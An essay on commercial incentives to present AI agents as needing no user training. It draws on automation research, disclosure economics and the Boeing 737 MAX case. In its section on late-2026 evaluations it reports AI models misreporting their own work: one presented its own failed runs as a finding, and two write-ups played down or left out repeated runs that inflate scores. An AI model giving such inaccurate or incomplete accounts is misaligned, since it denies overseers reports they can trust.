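# Commercial incentives to present AI systems as needing no user training

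## Claims that no training is needed, and the skill of supervising AI

Companies that sell AI systems often present them as products that staff can use immediately by typing requests in ordinary language, without taking a course or reading a manual. A no-training claim is a seller's statement or implication that people can use a product well without instruction, practice or expertise. Such claims appeal to buyers because training costs money and takes staff away from their jobs. They also raise a safety concern, because if sellers benefit from making a product sound effortless, they may understate the skill users need to notice and stop the system's mistakes. The best-known case outside AI is the 737 MAX airliner, which Boeing sold partly on the promise that pilots of the older 737 would need no simulator time.

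### One purchase, four claims

A building supplies wholesaler that handles 2,000 invoices a month might buy an AI agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks in several steps with limited direction from a person. The agent would read the supplier, amount and tax from each invoice, compare them with the purchase order, enter the invoice in the accounts and schedule the payment. The vendor's salesperson might tell the finance manager that her staff need no training and can start the same day.

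She could reasonably hear four different claims in this:

- There is no setup. The agent copes with the firm's accounting software and every supplier's layout from the first day. Some older invoice software needed sample documents from each supplier before it could read them, so "no training" may refer to the software and have nothing to do with staff.
- There is nothing to learn. A clerk can tell the agent what to do in plain English and find her way around the screen unaided.
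- The work needs no subject expertise. Someone who has never kept accounts can take over from someone who has.
- Nobody needs to watch. The agent either gets an invoice right or holds it back and asks.

In the third week, an invoice arrives from a regular supplier with a new bank account number. The amount matches the order, so the agent schedules the payment. The temp on duty, who started that morning, approves it. An experienced clerk would first have called the supplier on a number she already had, because a change of bank details is a common sign of fraud. The firm loses its money because approving payments still required someone who knew accounts and was paying attention, even though the salesperson was right that the agent needed no setup and the screen was easy to use.

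### Operating skill and supervisory skill

Operating skill is the ability to make a system produce output. Supervisory skill is the ability to judge a system's output or actions, notice failures and intervene in time. The temp had operating skill after ten minutes but lacked supervisory skill.

A plain-language interface reduces the skill needed to operate a system, because users no longer have to memorise commands, codes and menus. Supervising the system still requires knowing what a correct result looks like and where that particular system tends to fail, as well as having the original documents and the time and authority to stop a payment. The interface does not provide these by itself, and it may increase the need for them. People who could not keep accounts often could not use accounting software either, which kept them from processing payments, and an easier interface removes that unintended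 safeguard.

Design can also help the supervisor. An agent that shows each figure beside the invoice line it came from, or holds every payment to a new bank account, makes checking quicker and less demanding. An easy interface may therefore reduce the need for supervisory skill or leave it unchanged, and a buyer has to examine the particular product to find out which.

Even a clerk who knows the work can develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. She may miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or follow a wrong recommendation despite having the evidence against it in front of her. Suppose the wholesaler's agent gets 1% of invoices wrong, or 20 a month. A clerk who approves everything unread is right 99 times in 100, and for most of the month she sees no sign that she has stopped checking.

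The clerk needs calibrated trust, which means relying on a system to the degree that it is reliable on the task at hand. If she redoes all 2,000 invoices by hand, the agent has saved the firm nothing. But the agent might be nearly perfect on printed invoices from domestic suppliers and wrong one time in five on handwritten credit notes. If she gives both the same quick glance, she trusts the agent too much on the credit notes. She can learn the difference from instruction or from watching the agent fail, but if she learns by watching, the firm has to suffer some failures first.

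### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who must also monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than the routine work did, because it happens when something unusual is going on. But operators maintained their skill by doing that routine work. Those who seldom run the process by hand get slower and clumsier at it, and newcomers who have never run it by hand haven't developed the skill at all.

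Monitoring is itself hard. Bainbridge cited studies of vigilance in which even motivated people could not keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. When the computer decides faster than a person can, or weighs more information, the operator cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the result looks plausible. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

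That is the opposite of the salesperson's pitch, but it applies only partly to an accounts office. A plant operator may have minutes to act, whereas the clerk can leave a doubtful invoice until tomorrow and ask a colleague. Bainbridge also assumed that interventions would still matter when they came. A firm whose agent makes very few mistakes, all cheap to reverse, might sensibly stop watching it and accept the losses. How much training to give supervisors therefore depends on how good the systems have become.

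### What supervisors have to catch in late 2026

The systems are very good. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model of that name scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 on an index that combines many tests of AI ability. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick (2026) describes how he asked Fable in a single prompt to turn a small USB keyboard into a game console, a job for which he knew of no public instructions. He reports that the model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six working games at the first attempt.

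AI agents have improved quickly at paid work, though from a low start. The Remote Labor Index gives them real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's. When the index came out, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5, an earlier model than Fable 5.2, reached 15.8%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that a second AI agent criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. Most of the projects still fell short of professional quality, so human review was still needed even with an AI reviewer.

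Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tried the leading models on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported in November that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The six included Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a buyer relying on benchmark scores could easily have expected more of them.

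An earlier round in October gives a better idea of the problems a supervisor faces. Across its 11 tasks, the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, caught the mistake because they knew how such experiments go wrong. A manager who read only the conclusions would probably have passed the finding on.

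These are a few tasks from one organisation, whose own staff set the standard, and they lean towards research and design. Posting invoices is more routine, and in the October round models did better at clearly defined tasks than at open-ended ones. The score of zero is also partly due to how the tasks were selected. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Tasks need less supervision as models master them, and a test that drops those tasks will not measure the change.

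Some failures are hard to see because the AI describes its work persuasively. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe giving Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a better way of training a model. Both struggled, and both repeated nearly identical training runs, which can raise the score by chance even when the method doesn't work. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The researchers ended up checking every result, which requires knowing why repeated runs inflate a score and where to look for them. Newer models have since replaced both, so the episode is better evidence of the kind of checking required than of how often the problem now occurs.

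Omissions can be harder still to notice. *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on tax work from Surge AI, which supplies data to AI developers, opens with a woman who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly told her that either date would satisfy the residence condition for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It did not mention that she would stop meeting the condition around the end of August 2027, which matters if the sale is delayed. Every sentence in the answer was correct, so a reader would spot the gap only by already knowing that the seller must have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale. Surge has a reason to advertise such weaknesses because its customers want to fix them, but anyone can check this example against the tax rule.

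Models also differ in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, takes the factual questions that a model fails to answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. The firm calls this the "hallucination rate". *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published the month before, reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

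The figure measures how often a model guesses wrongly, rather than declining, when it doesn't know the answer, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. If a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions, a rate of 59% means that it guesses wrongly on about 24 of the other 40 and declines the remaining 16. The user receives 84 answers, and more than a quarter of them are false. At a rate of 4%, the user receives about 62 answers, of which one or two are false. A person who learned how far to trust a model on the second system would trust the first far too much. General ability doesn't indicate a model's rate, since GPT-6.2 Astra came second only to Fable 5.2 for accuracy on the same test. However, the questions test recall, and an agent reading an amount off an invoice has a task that is easier to get right and to check.

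Mollick thinks the main weaknesses of the best models are no longer simple errors. Fable rebuilt a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick checked the result himself and with other AI systems, and found no major mistakes. But the first version was dull, and its confident readings of the poems didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. The model fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it had identified none of them unprompted. If he is right, supervising AI is becoming less like proofreading and more like editing, which most people find harder to learn.

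### The thesis in four links

The claim that commercial incentives make AI less safe in this way depends on four steps, all of which must be true. If each step had a 70% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all four were true would be 24%.

1. Sellers gain from understating training. The wholesaler's vendor wins the order by promising a same-day start. If buyers check references or cancel after the first lost payment, overselling may cost the vendor more than it earns.

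2. Sellers' claims do understate it. A seller can do this without lying, by praising the product and saying nothing about checking. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has a heading that promises "Professional outputs that match industry standards", for instance, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, allowed that the models may take "a little extra work". Contracts and manuals may be franker than either.

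3. Users supervise worse as a result. The fair comparison is with the same users after an honest pitch. The temp might have approved the payment whatever the salesperson had said, and a warning that nobody reads changes nothing.

4. Harm follows. Poor supervision does damage only when the system errs and nothing else catches the error. The wholesaler's bank might have queried the new account, or the firm might require a second signature above a certain sum.

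## Why sellers might understate training, in economic theory

The buyer of an AI system pays for training on top of the price. Most of this cost never appears on the vendor's invoice, because it consists of wages for hours that staff spend learning instead of doing their jobs. A vendor that mentions the cost makes its product look more expensive, so a vendor that omits it may sell more. Whether the omission is profitable depends on how many extra sales it brings and how much of the damage done by untrained users affects the vendor.

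### A worked example

Suppose an insurer is considering an AI agent for 500 claims staff. The figures are invented. The vendor charges $30 per user per month, or $180,000 a year. Each person needs eight hours of training to supervise the agent properly. Staff time costs the insurer $60 an hour, so training adds $240,000. Without the training, staff miss mistakes by the agent that cost the insurer $300,000 over the year.

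| Cost to the insurer in the first year | With training | Without training |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| Training | $240,000 | $0 |
| Losses from missed mistakes | $0 | $300,000 |
| Total | $420,000 | $480,000 |

Training is worth buying because it prevents $60,000 more in losses than it costs, but it also more than doubles the cost of the agent. If the agent does $350,000 worth of work a year, the insurer shouldn't buy the agent, but a manager who looks only at the subscription expects to gain $170,000.

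The vendor makes a margin of $100,000 on the contract. If it tells the insurer about the training, it has a 0.4 chance of closing the sale, so it can expect $40,000 on average. If it stays silent, the chance rises to 0.6, but a silent sale has two costs. The vendor loses $5,000 through damage to its reputation, and it bears a share, s, of the insurer's losses through refunds or legal claims. Silence therefore pays while

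0.6 × (95,000 − 300,000s) > 40,000,

which is true when s is below about 9.4%.

At s = 2%, the vendor pays $6,000 of the losses and can expect $53,400 from staying silent, $13,400 more than from disclosing. At s = 10%, it pays $30,000 and can expect $39,000 from staying silent, $1,000 less than from disclosing. Contracts and liability law largely determine s.

The result depends on how much silence helps sales and how much it damages the vendor's reputation. If silence raises the chance of a sale only from 0.4 to 0.45, it stops paying once s reaches about 2%. If the damage to reputation cost a third of the margin instead of a twentieth, the vendor would gain nothing from silence even if it bore none of the losses.

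The example also assumes that buyers infer nothing when a seller doesn't mention training. An experienced purchasing manager might take the silence as a warning.

### Why silence should make buyers suspicious

Two economists argued in 1981 that a seller often can't gain by hiding bad news. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a man who sells apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds up to 100 apples, that the seller knows the exact number, and that he cannot lie about it. If he says there are at least six, buyers conclude there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they assume the box is empty. He therefore does best to state the true number, even if he has no competitors and will never see these customers again.

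Suppose five vendors sell similar agents that require 2, 4, 8, 12 and 24 hours of training. If none of them gives a figure, buyers assume the average, which is 10. This overstates the training required by the vendors at 2, 4 and 8 hours, so they publish their figures. Buyers now know that a vendor without a published figure requires either 12 or 24 hours, which averages 18, so the vendor at 12 publishes as well. Buyers can then infer that the last vendor requires 24 hours. Economists call this process unravelling.

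Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several facts about his product but cannot misreport them. If the buyer can tell when he is withholding something, he ends up disclosing everything that matters to her decision.

Milgrom then supposed that the buyer can take in only some of the facts. In one equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the salesman reports only the most favourable ones. An AI vendor with 20 facts and time to present five might talk about speed, price and accuracy and leave out training. The buyer in Milgrom's model isn't fooled, because she assumes that whatever the salesman left out is no better than the worst thing he showed her. But an AI buyer who reasons this way still doesn't know how many hours of training to plan for.

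Written material can be selective in the same way. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model has a lower projected lifetime cost, counting purchase and fuel. An AI vendor's chart could compare subscription costs with hours saved and leave out training, even though every figure in it was correct.

Unravelling applies to AI sales only where vendors make claims that somebody can check. Grossman contrasts the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can count, with a promise that a product will "make the buyer happy", which no third party can verify. "No training needed" is closer to the promise, because a clerk who gets output on her first morning has, in one sense, needed no training. A vendor could instead publish a checkable figure, such as the share of planted errors that claims staff catch after two hours' instruction.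 If several vendors did so, buyers would have good reason to be suspicious of the others.

For silence to reveal a bad result, buyers must also know that the seller has a result. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose product tests are occasionally inconclusive. He announces good results and withholds bad ones, so buyers can't be sure whether his silence means a bad result or none. Suppose half of all agents require 2 hours of user training and half require 20, and that only vendors with a good result publish it. If 20% of vendors have no usable result, buyers should expect a silent vendor's agent to require 17 hours. If 80% have none, buyers should expect 12, so a vendor that knows its agent requires 20 gains more by staying quiet. Many AI vendors may not know how much training their users need, particularly for a model released a few weeks ago. The more vendors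 there are in that position, the less reason buyers have to treat silence as a bad sign, and the more it helps vendors that are withholding bad results.

Buyers also have to know what to ask. If the insurer asks how many hours other customers' staff needed, it can infer a good deal from a vague reply. Grossman concedes that his result doesn't cover products, such as houses, with so many possible defects that a buyer doesn't know what to ask. Operating skill is easy to ask about, but supervisory skill is more like the house, because the buyer would need some idea of how the agent fails before she could ask whether her staff would notice.

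Finally, buyers have to draw the right conclusion from a seller's silence, and in practice many don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player had private information and could choose whether to disclose it to another. Players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many recipients were not sceptical enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback. The game was simple, and its players had much less at stake than a company buying software. But a firm buying its first AI agent also lacks feedback on such purchases, though a large purchasing department may have had plenty.

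### When buyers leave training out of the sum

If enough buyers overlook a cost, competition may not lead sellers to disclose it. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) defines a shrouded attribute as a product feature that the seller hides even though it could reveal it at almost no cost. The paper gives the example of ink-jet printers, which manufacturers sell cheaply while making money on the cartridges. In one survey it cites, only 3% of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the printer.

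Some buyers in their model are myopic, meaning they don't think about the extra cost unless somebody points it out. The rest are sophisticated buyers, who expect the cost and can avoid it with some effort.

Gabaix and Laibson illustrate this with a hotel room that costs $100 to provide. The hotel also sells $20 worth of extras, such as parking and phone calls, which cost it nothing. A sophisticated guest can avoid the extras with $10 worth of inconvenience, for instance by bringing a mobile phone. Competition forces the hotel to use its profit on the extras to lower the room price. If 60% of guests are myopic and buy the extras, the extras bring in an average of $12 per guest, and the room sells for $88. A sophisticated guest pays that $88 and bears $10 worth of inconvenience, for a total of $98.

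Suppose a rival charges $100 with all extras free and advertises the first hotel's hidden charge. Guests who learn from the advertisement can then stay at the first hotel, avoid the extras and pay the equivalent of $98, so the rival gains no customers by educating them. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". If only 40% of guests were myopic, the room would cost $92 and a sophisticated guest would pay the equivalent of $102, so she would choose the rival. Hotels can keep hiding the charge if the share of myopic guests is greater than the cost of avoiding the extras divided by their price, which here is 10/20, or one half.

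The hotel keeps the $20 it charges for parking, but the AI vendor keeps neither the $240,000 the insurer spends on training nor the $300,000 the insurer loses without training. The vendor therefore has no hidden profit to subsidize a cheaper subscription, and a well-informed buyer has no bargain to exploit. A rival whose agent requires two hours of training instead of eight can advertise the difference and win customers. The curse of debiasing thus only weakly supports the idea that AI vendors will hide the need for training.

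Two other arguments in the same paper fit better. The first is that some people would not buy at all if they knew the full cost, like the owner of a $50 printer who doesn't realise that running it will cost at least ten times as much. A firm that explains the cost drives these people out of the market and loses their business. The insurer's vendor faces this problem when disclosure cuts its chance of a sale from 0.6 to 0.4. Gabaix and Laibson also suggest that buyers may associate bad news only with the firm that tells them. A vendor that warns customers about supervision could then lose the order to a competitor whose agent needs just as much supervision.

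Charging by usage makes AI more like the printer. If a vendor bills for computing, an untrained user who needs five attempts at a task pays for all five. Teaching her to get it right the first time would reduce her bill, unless she then gave the agent more work.

Buyers learn from experience. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study in which bank customers paid less in avoidable fees the longer they had held their accounts. They expect hidden charges to fade as a product ages, although new customers arrive, old ones forget, and firms invent new charges. AI products have little time to age this way. Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 within months, and a user who had learned where the first model failed could not assume that the second failed in the same places. If the newer model makes fewer mistakes, the user may also have less to learn.

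Outside bodies such as consumer magazines can also educate buyers. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis do something similar for AI models, but benchmark scores don't measure how many hours of training the insurer's claims staff will need.

Buyers' ignorance does not prove that a seller is hiding something, because the information may be hard to obtain. Gabaix and Laibson suggest checking whether the seller has made it harder to find than necessary. They found that on Hewlett-Packard's website, the cost of printing took more clicks to reach from a printer's home page than any other information about the printer. The equivalent check for an AI vendor is whether it puts advice about supervision next to its sales claims or only deep in the manual.

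Unravelling fits a large organisation with an experienced purchasing department better than a ten-person firm that signs up online with a credit card. Shrouding is more plausible for the small firm, which may never have bought anything like an AI agent and has nobody whose job is to ask about hidden costs.

### What holds sellers back

The vendor in the worked example makes one sale and collects one year's margin, but most AI vendors sell subscriptions and want them renewed. Suppose customers told about training at the start stay for three years on average, and the losses from untrained staff occur only in the first year. Disclosure is then worth 0.4 × $300,000, or $120,000. With s at 2%, silence is worth more than that only if customers who weren't told stay for more than about 2.1 years on average. If they all cancel after the first year, silence is worth $53,400, less than half as much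 as disclosure.

Cancellation penalizes the seller only when customers connect their losses with the missing training. The insurer might blame a careless clerk instead. It might also have built so much of its work around the agent that leaving would cost more than staying.

A vendor that understates training can also lose future customers by damaging its reputation. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, point out that economists have long seen reputations and brand names as a way to make firms keep their promises without a court. A firm has reason to keep its promises if it would lose more in future sales than it could gain now by cheating. This incentive is strong for a well-known AI company whose large customers share their experiences with each other, but weaker for a start-up that may run out of money before a bad reputation hurts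 its sales.

Vendors can also sell the training. With s at 2%, the insurer's vendor does better by disclosing once it makes $33,500 on a course, or $67 per user, provided the fee doesn't put off more buyers. The insurer could afford this, since training leaves it $60,000 better off before any fee. A vendor with courses to sell has a reason to mention training and may even exaggerate the need for it.

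Revenue from usage can be much larger than revenue from subscriptions. *Delegation and Oversight* (Caro-Burnett, 2026) refers to a March 2026 remark by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, that he expects an engineer on a $500,000 salary to use at least $250,000 of AI tokens a year and would worry about one who didn't. Tokens are the small units of text by which vendors measure usage. A vendor that charges by usage therefore has good reason to teach customers to use its product, but it has more to gain from teaching them to hand over work than from teaching them to supervise that work or to recognise when not to hand it over.

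Large buyers can negotiate. Training makes the insurer and the vendor $60,000 better off together, so if both know this, they can agree on a contract that includes training and share the gain. Caro-Burnett notes that big customers may also bargain over permissions, monitoring and limits on what the AI can do alone. Some public buyers might reward vendors for being open. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of what AI vendors tell public-sector customers about their systems, researchers asked interviewees about incentives such as certification, preferred marketplace listing and faster contract processing.

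Bargaining power helps only if the buyer uses it to get better training, and a large buyer may want to keep training costs down as much as the seller does. Southwest Airlines, a large and expert customer, used its position to negotiate a discount from Boeing that would apply if 737 MAX pilots turned out to need simulator training.

A buyer can also ask the vendor to back its claim with money. Grossman argues that a warranty can replace disclosure when buyers cannot check quality, because they will infer low quality from a seller's offer of less than full cover. In the worked example, full cover means s = 100%, and the vendor would lose $205,000 on every sale to a customer whose staff remained untrained. A vendor that believed its no-training claim would expect full cover to cost it little.

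However, even a vendor with an excellent product might not want to offer such a warranty, so a refusal is weaker evidence of a poor product than it might seem. Grossman's basic model assumes that the buyer can't affect the chance of a breakdown, but an insurer that knew the vendor would pay for mistakes would have less reason to look for them. Grossman was surprised that sellers don't offer warranties more often, and remarked that he could insure against theft but not through the company that sold him a burglar alarm.

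### Matching autonomy to the user

In the examples so far, every user needs the same training and gets the same product. AI companies usually sell several products, from basic chatbots to agents that can edit files and run programs, and some customers can gain more from these products than others. Caro-Burnett models how a provider would design and price such a range of products.

Each product in the model has a price, an interface and a limit on how much of a task the AI may do alone. The interface includes the tools for directing and overseeing the AI, such as permission settings, activity logs and approval controls. Users differ in their readiness to delegate, x. Doing the whole task herself is worth 1 to any user, and handing it to an error-free AI would be worth x, which is always more than 1. A user may be more ready because she knows the task well, can explain what she wants or would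 save a lot of time. Each user knows her own readiness, but the provider doesn't.

Once she has chosen a product, the AI estimates how reliable it will be on her task and either stops or offers to continue. The expected loss from its errors is

1 / (κ × θ × I),

where κ is the general precision of the technology, θ is this AI's reliability on this task and I is the richness of the interface. An interface twice as rich halves the loss.

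The AI's objective differs slightly from the user's. A user with x = 1.5 gets 1 by doing the work herself, so delegation is worthwhile for her if the expected loss is below 0.5. The AI's objective leaves out this alternative, so it offers to continue whenever the loss is below 1.5. If the loss is 0.8, the AI still offers, and she gets 0.7 instead of 1 if she accepts. She sees the offer but not the loss, so she has to judge by the average loss over all the cases in which the AI would make an offer.

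Under certain assumptions about how readiness and reliability vary, Caro-Burnett proves that the most profitable product range gives readier users at least as much AI autonomy and at least as rich an interface as less ready ones, and usually more of both. Readier users gain more from each piece of work they hand over, so they want to hand over more. The more the AI does for them, the more valuable it is to reduce its errors, so they benefit more from a richer interface, even though one might expect experienced users to need fewer controls. The least ready users may get only a basic product that does no complex work alone. The provider also has a commercial reason to limit autonomy in its cheaper products, because readier users would otherwise switch to them.

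Caro-Burnett compared this result with 35 AI products and deployments in May 2026, using ChatGPT to help score each for autonomy and richness of interface. The correlation between the two scores was 0.55 overall and 0.90 among the 14 general-purpose commercial products. Caro-Burnett chose the products to illustrate how designs vary, so the figures are not an estimate for the whole market.

The result is fairly reassuring for buyers. The provider makes the most money by selling the most autonomy to the people who benefit most from it, along with better oversight tools. However, readiness in the model measures the value of delegation, not skill at supervising. A busy manager who saves hours by delegating counts as very ready even if she would never notice a wrong figure in the output.

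The model also assumes that users judge their own readiness correctly. Suppose a user's true readiness is 1.2 but she believes it is 1.6, and the average loss when the AI offers to continue is 0.4. She expects delegation to be worth 1.2, which is 0.2 more than doing the work herself, so she will pay up to 0.2 for a product with full autonomy. Delegation is actually worth 0.8, so she loses 0.2 on the work and up to another 0.2 on the price.

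Her mistake also affects what the AI does, because in the model the AI infers a user's readiness from the product she has bought. If she has bought the one designed for users at 1.6, the AI will offer to continue at any expected loss up to 1.6, whereas it would have stopped at 1.2 if it had used her true readiness. An overconfident user therefore gets an AI that offers to continue more often when it is unreliable.

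A provider could train a user, which would make her better prepared to use the system and willing to pay more for it. Claiming that she needs no training costs less and may raise her confidence just as much, at least until she sees the results. Users who underestimate their ability buy too little, so the provider gains by correcting them. It has no such reason to correct overconfident users before the sale, and some experiments suggest that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it.

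A provider might also prefer to leave users unsure how ready they are. In *Screening with Persuasion*, Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2025) study a seller who controls both its prices and what buyers learn about the product's value to them. The seller does best by grouping together buyers who value the product differently, giving everyone in a group the same information, and offering a limited number of products. An AI provider that followed this strategy might describe a plan as suitable for most teams without offering a test of each user's readiness. Buyers in this model still interpret vague information correctly, so it better explains why a seller might be vague than why users would be overconfident.

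## The Boeing 737 MAX and its pilot training

Boeing left a record, as companies rarely do, of why it told customers that a product needed little training. After two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people, the US House Transportation Committee obtained the company's emails, instant messages and design records, and interviewed the managers who had run the programme. The committee published its findings in September 2020 in its *Final Committee Report*. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report and judged Boeing harshly, but they quoted the company's documents at length and included some of its replies.

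### What Boeing promised its customers

The MAX was a new version of the 737 NG, or "Next Generation", which airlines already flew. Boeing developed the MAX under pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo. A pilot qualified on one model needs differences training before flying a related one. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), grades this training from Level A to Level E. For Level A, a pilot may have to read only highlighted pages of a manual. Level B can consist of a lecture or a computer course, followed by a test. Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself.

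Boeing wanted the MAX to need no more than Level B training. In May 2013 Michael Teal, the programme's chief project engineer, told senior colleagues in an email that the limit was 16 hours. He later told the committee's staff that Level B was a "design objective" and that his job included making sure the aircraft met it.

A simulator course would have cost airlines money, but the shortage of simulators may have been the bigger obstacle. In January 2020 there were only 34 full-motion MAX simulators in the world, and American Airlines had one for its 4,200 737 pilots. If two pilots shared each three-hour session and the simulator ran 20 hours a day, American would need 315 days to train everyone, and until then it would have fewer pilots available for MAX flights.

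In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, its first US customer for the MAX. Boeing agreed to pay $1 million for every MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the old and new models interchangeably, whatever the reason. If the FAA required more than 10 hours of training, or any simulator time, Boeing would also reimburse Southwest's direct training costs beyond the first 10 hours.

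The House Transportation Committee concluded that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million under this contract. In October 2019 Southwest had 34 grounded MAX aircraft, 246 more on firm order and options to buy another 115. At $1 million per aircraft, the total is $395 million. This is probably too high, because Southwest might never have used its options, and without them the total falls to $280 million. The contract also tied the $1 million to whether pilots could switch between the models, and they might well have been able to after one simulator session. On a narrow reading, a simulator requirement would have required Boeing to pay only the extra training costs.

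However, the estimate covers only one airline. Keith Leverkuhn, the general manager of the MAX programme, told the committee's staff that if Boeing had not achieved Level B, the "larger impact" would have been compensating airlines in some way.

The contract resembled a warranty, which in Grossman's theory signals a confident seller, but it required Boeing to pay if pilots needed too much training, not if they had too little. Boeing could avoid paying by building an aircraft that 737 NG pilots could fly safely after a short course, or by persuading the FAA that it had built one.

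Boeing made the same promise to other airlines before the FAA had decided anything. In March 2014 it told Ethiopian Airlines in a slide that training would be "limited to Level B Training only", with a small note that this was pending certification. In July 2014 it announced in a press release, without that note, that pilots of the 737 NG "will not require a simulator course" to move to the MAX. An official at Rockwell Collins, an aerospace company, wrote to the FAA in April 2015 to ask whether it had agreed to this. The FAA had not, and it did not give its provisional decision until August 2016, 25 months after the press release.

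### How the FAA came to agree

The FAA office in Seattle that would set the training requirement initially disagreed with Boeing's plan to train pilots without a simulator, as its manager wrote to a superior in May 2015. The manager listed six new systems on the MAX that might require more training, and thought at least one would need a full flight simulator. The list did not include the software that later contributed to both crashes. The manager also remarked that manufacturers commonly ask for minimal pilot training because of the cost to their customers, which suggests that Boeing's aim was normal for the industry.

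Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, had to coordinate the training requirement with the FAA. In December 2014 he told a colleague that he would get the blame if Boeing lost Level B. Two months later he asked Leverkuhn and Teal to intervene because the FAA would not give even a preliminary view until it had finished flight tests in late 2016. In November 2015 he wrote that failing to get Level B for one of the six systems would be "a planet-killer for the MAX".

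After its flight tests, the FAA believed Boeing had resolved the agency's concerns, and it settled on Level B training. It later estimated that pilots could finish the approved computer course in about two hours, an eighth of the limit in Teal's email. A month after the decision, Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for helping to develop the Level B training.

### How the goal shaped the aircraft and its manual

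The software missing from the FAA's list was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It pushes the aircraft's nose down when a sensor near the nose indicates that the wings are meeting the air at too steep an angle. It does this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Boeing had never put MCAS on a commercial aircraft before.

In May 2013 a group of Boeing employees met to discuss what to call MCAS. According to an entry in the company's tracking database, every new "buzzword" cost Boeing and the airlines money because it meant changing manuals and training. The entry suggested dropping the name MCAS and treating the software as part of the speed trim system, an older function that also moves the stabilizer. A June summary of the group's conclusions warned of "greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was new. The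 group decided to use the name only inside the company and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. A Boeing employee authorised by the FAA to do certification work on its behalf approved the plan.

These records are the best evidence that the cost of training affected what Boeing told other people. Boeing replied to the House Transportation Committee that the team had decided to keep the name MCAS. The committee accepted that the description was technically accurate, that no senior managers attended the meeting, and that Boeing did tell the FAA about MCAS, sometimes describing it as a new function. But the committee objected to the reason Boeing's staff gave for playing MCAS down.

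On the morning of 30 March 2016, Leverkuhn and Teal approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds, and Boeing raised the limit on how far it could move the stabilizer from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. About three hours later, Forkner emailed the FAA to ask if Boeing could remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual and training material. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner did.

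Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, told Congress that the company had wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft without adding details they could not use. Extra pages do make it harder for pilots to find things quickly in a manual, but in 2013 Boeing's staff recorded a different reason for leaving MCAS out of it. Indonesian investigators found that pilots who didn't know about MCAS could mistake it for speed trim, which moves the stabilizer more slowly, so the omission may have made a failure harder to diagnose.

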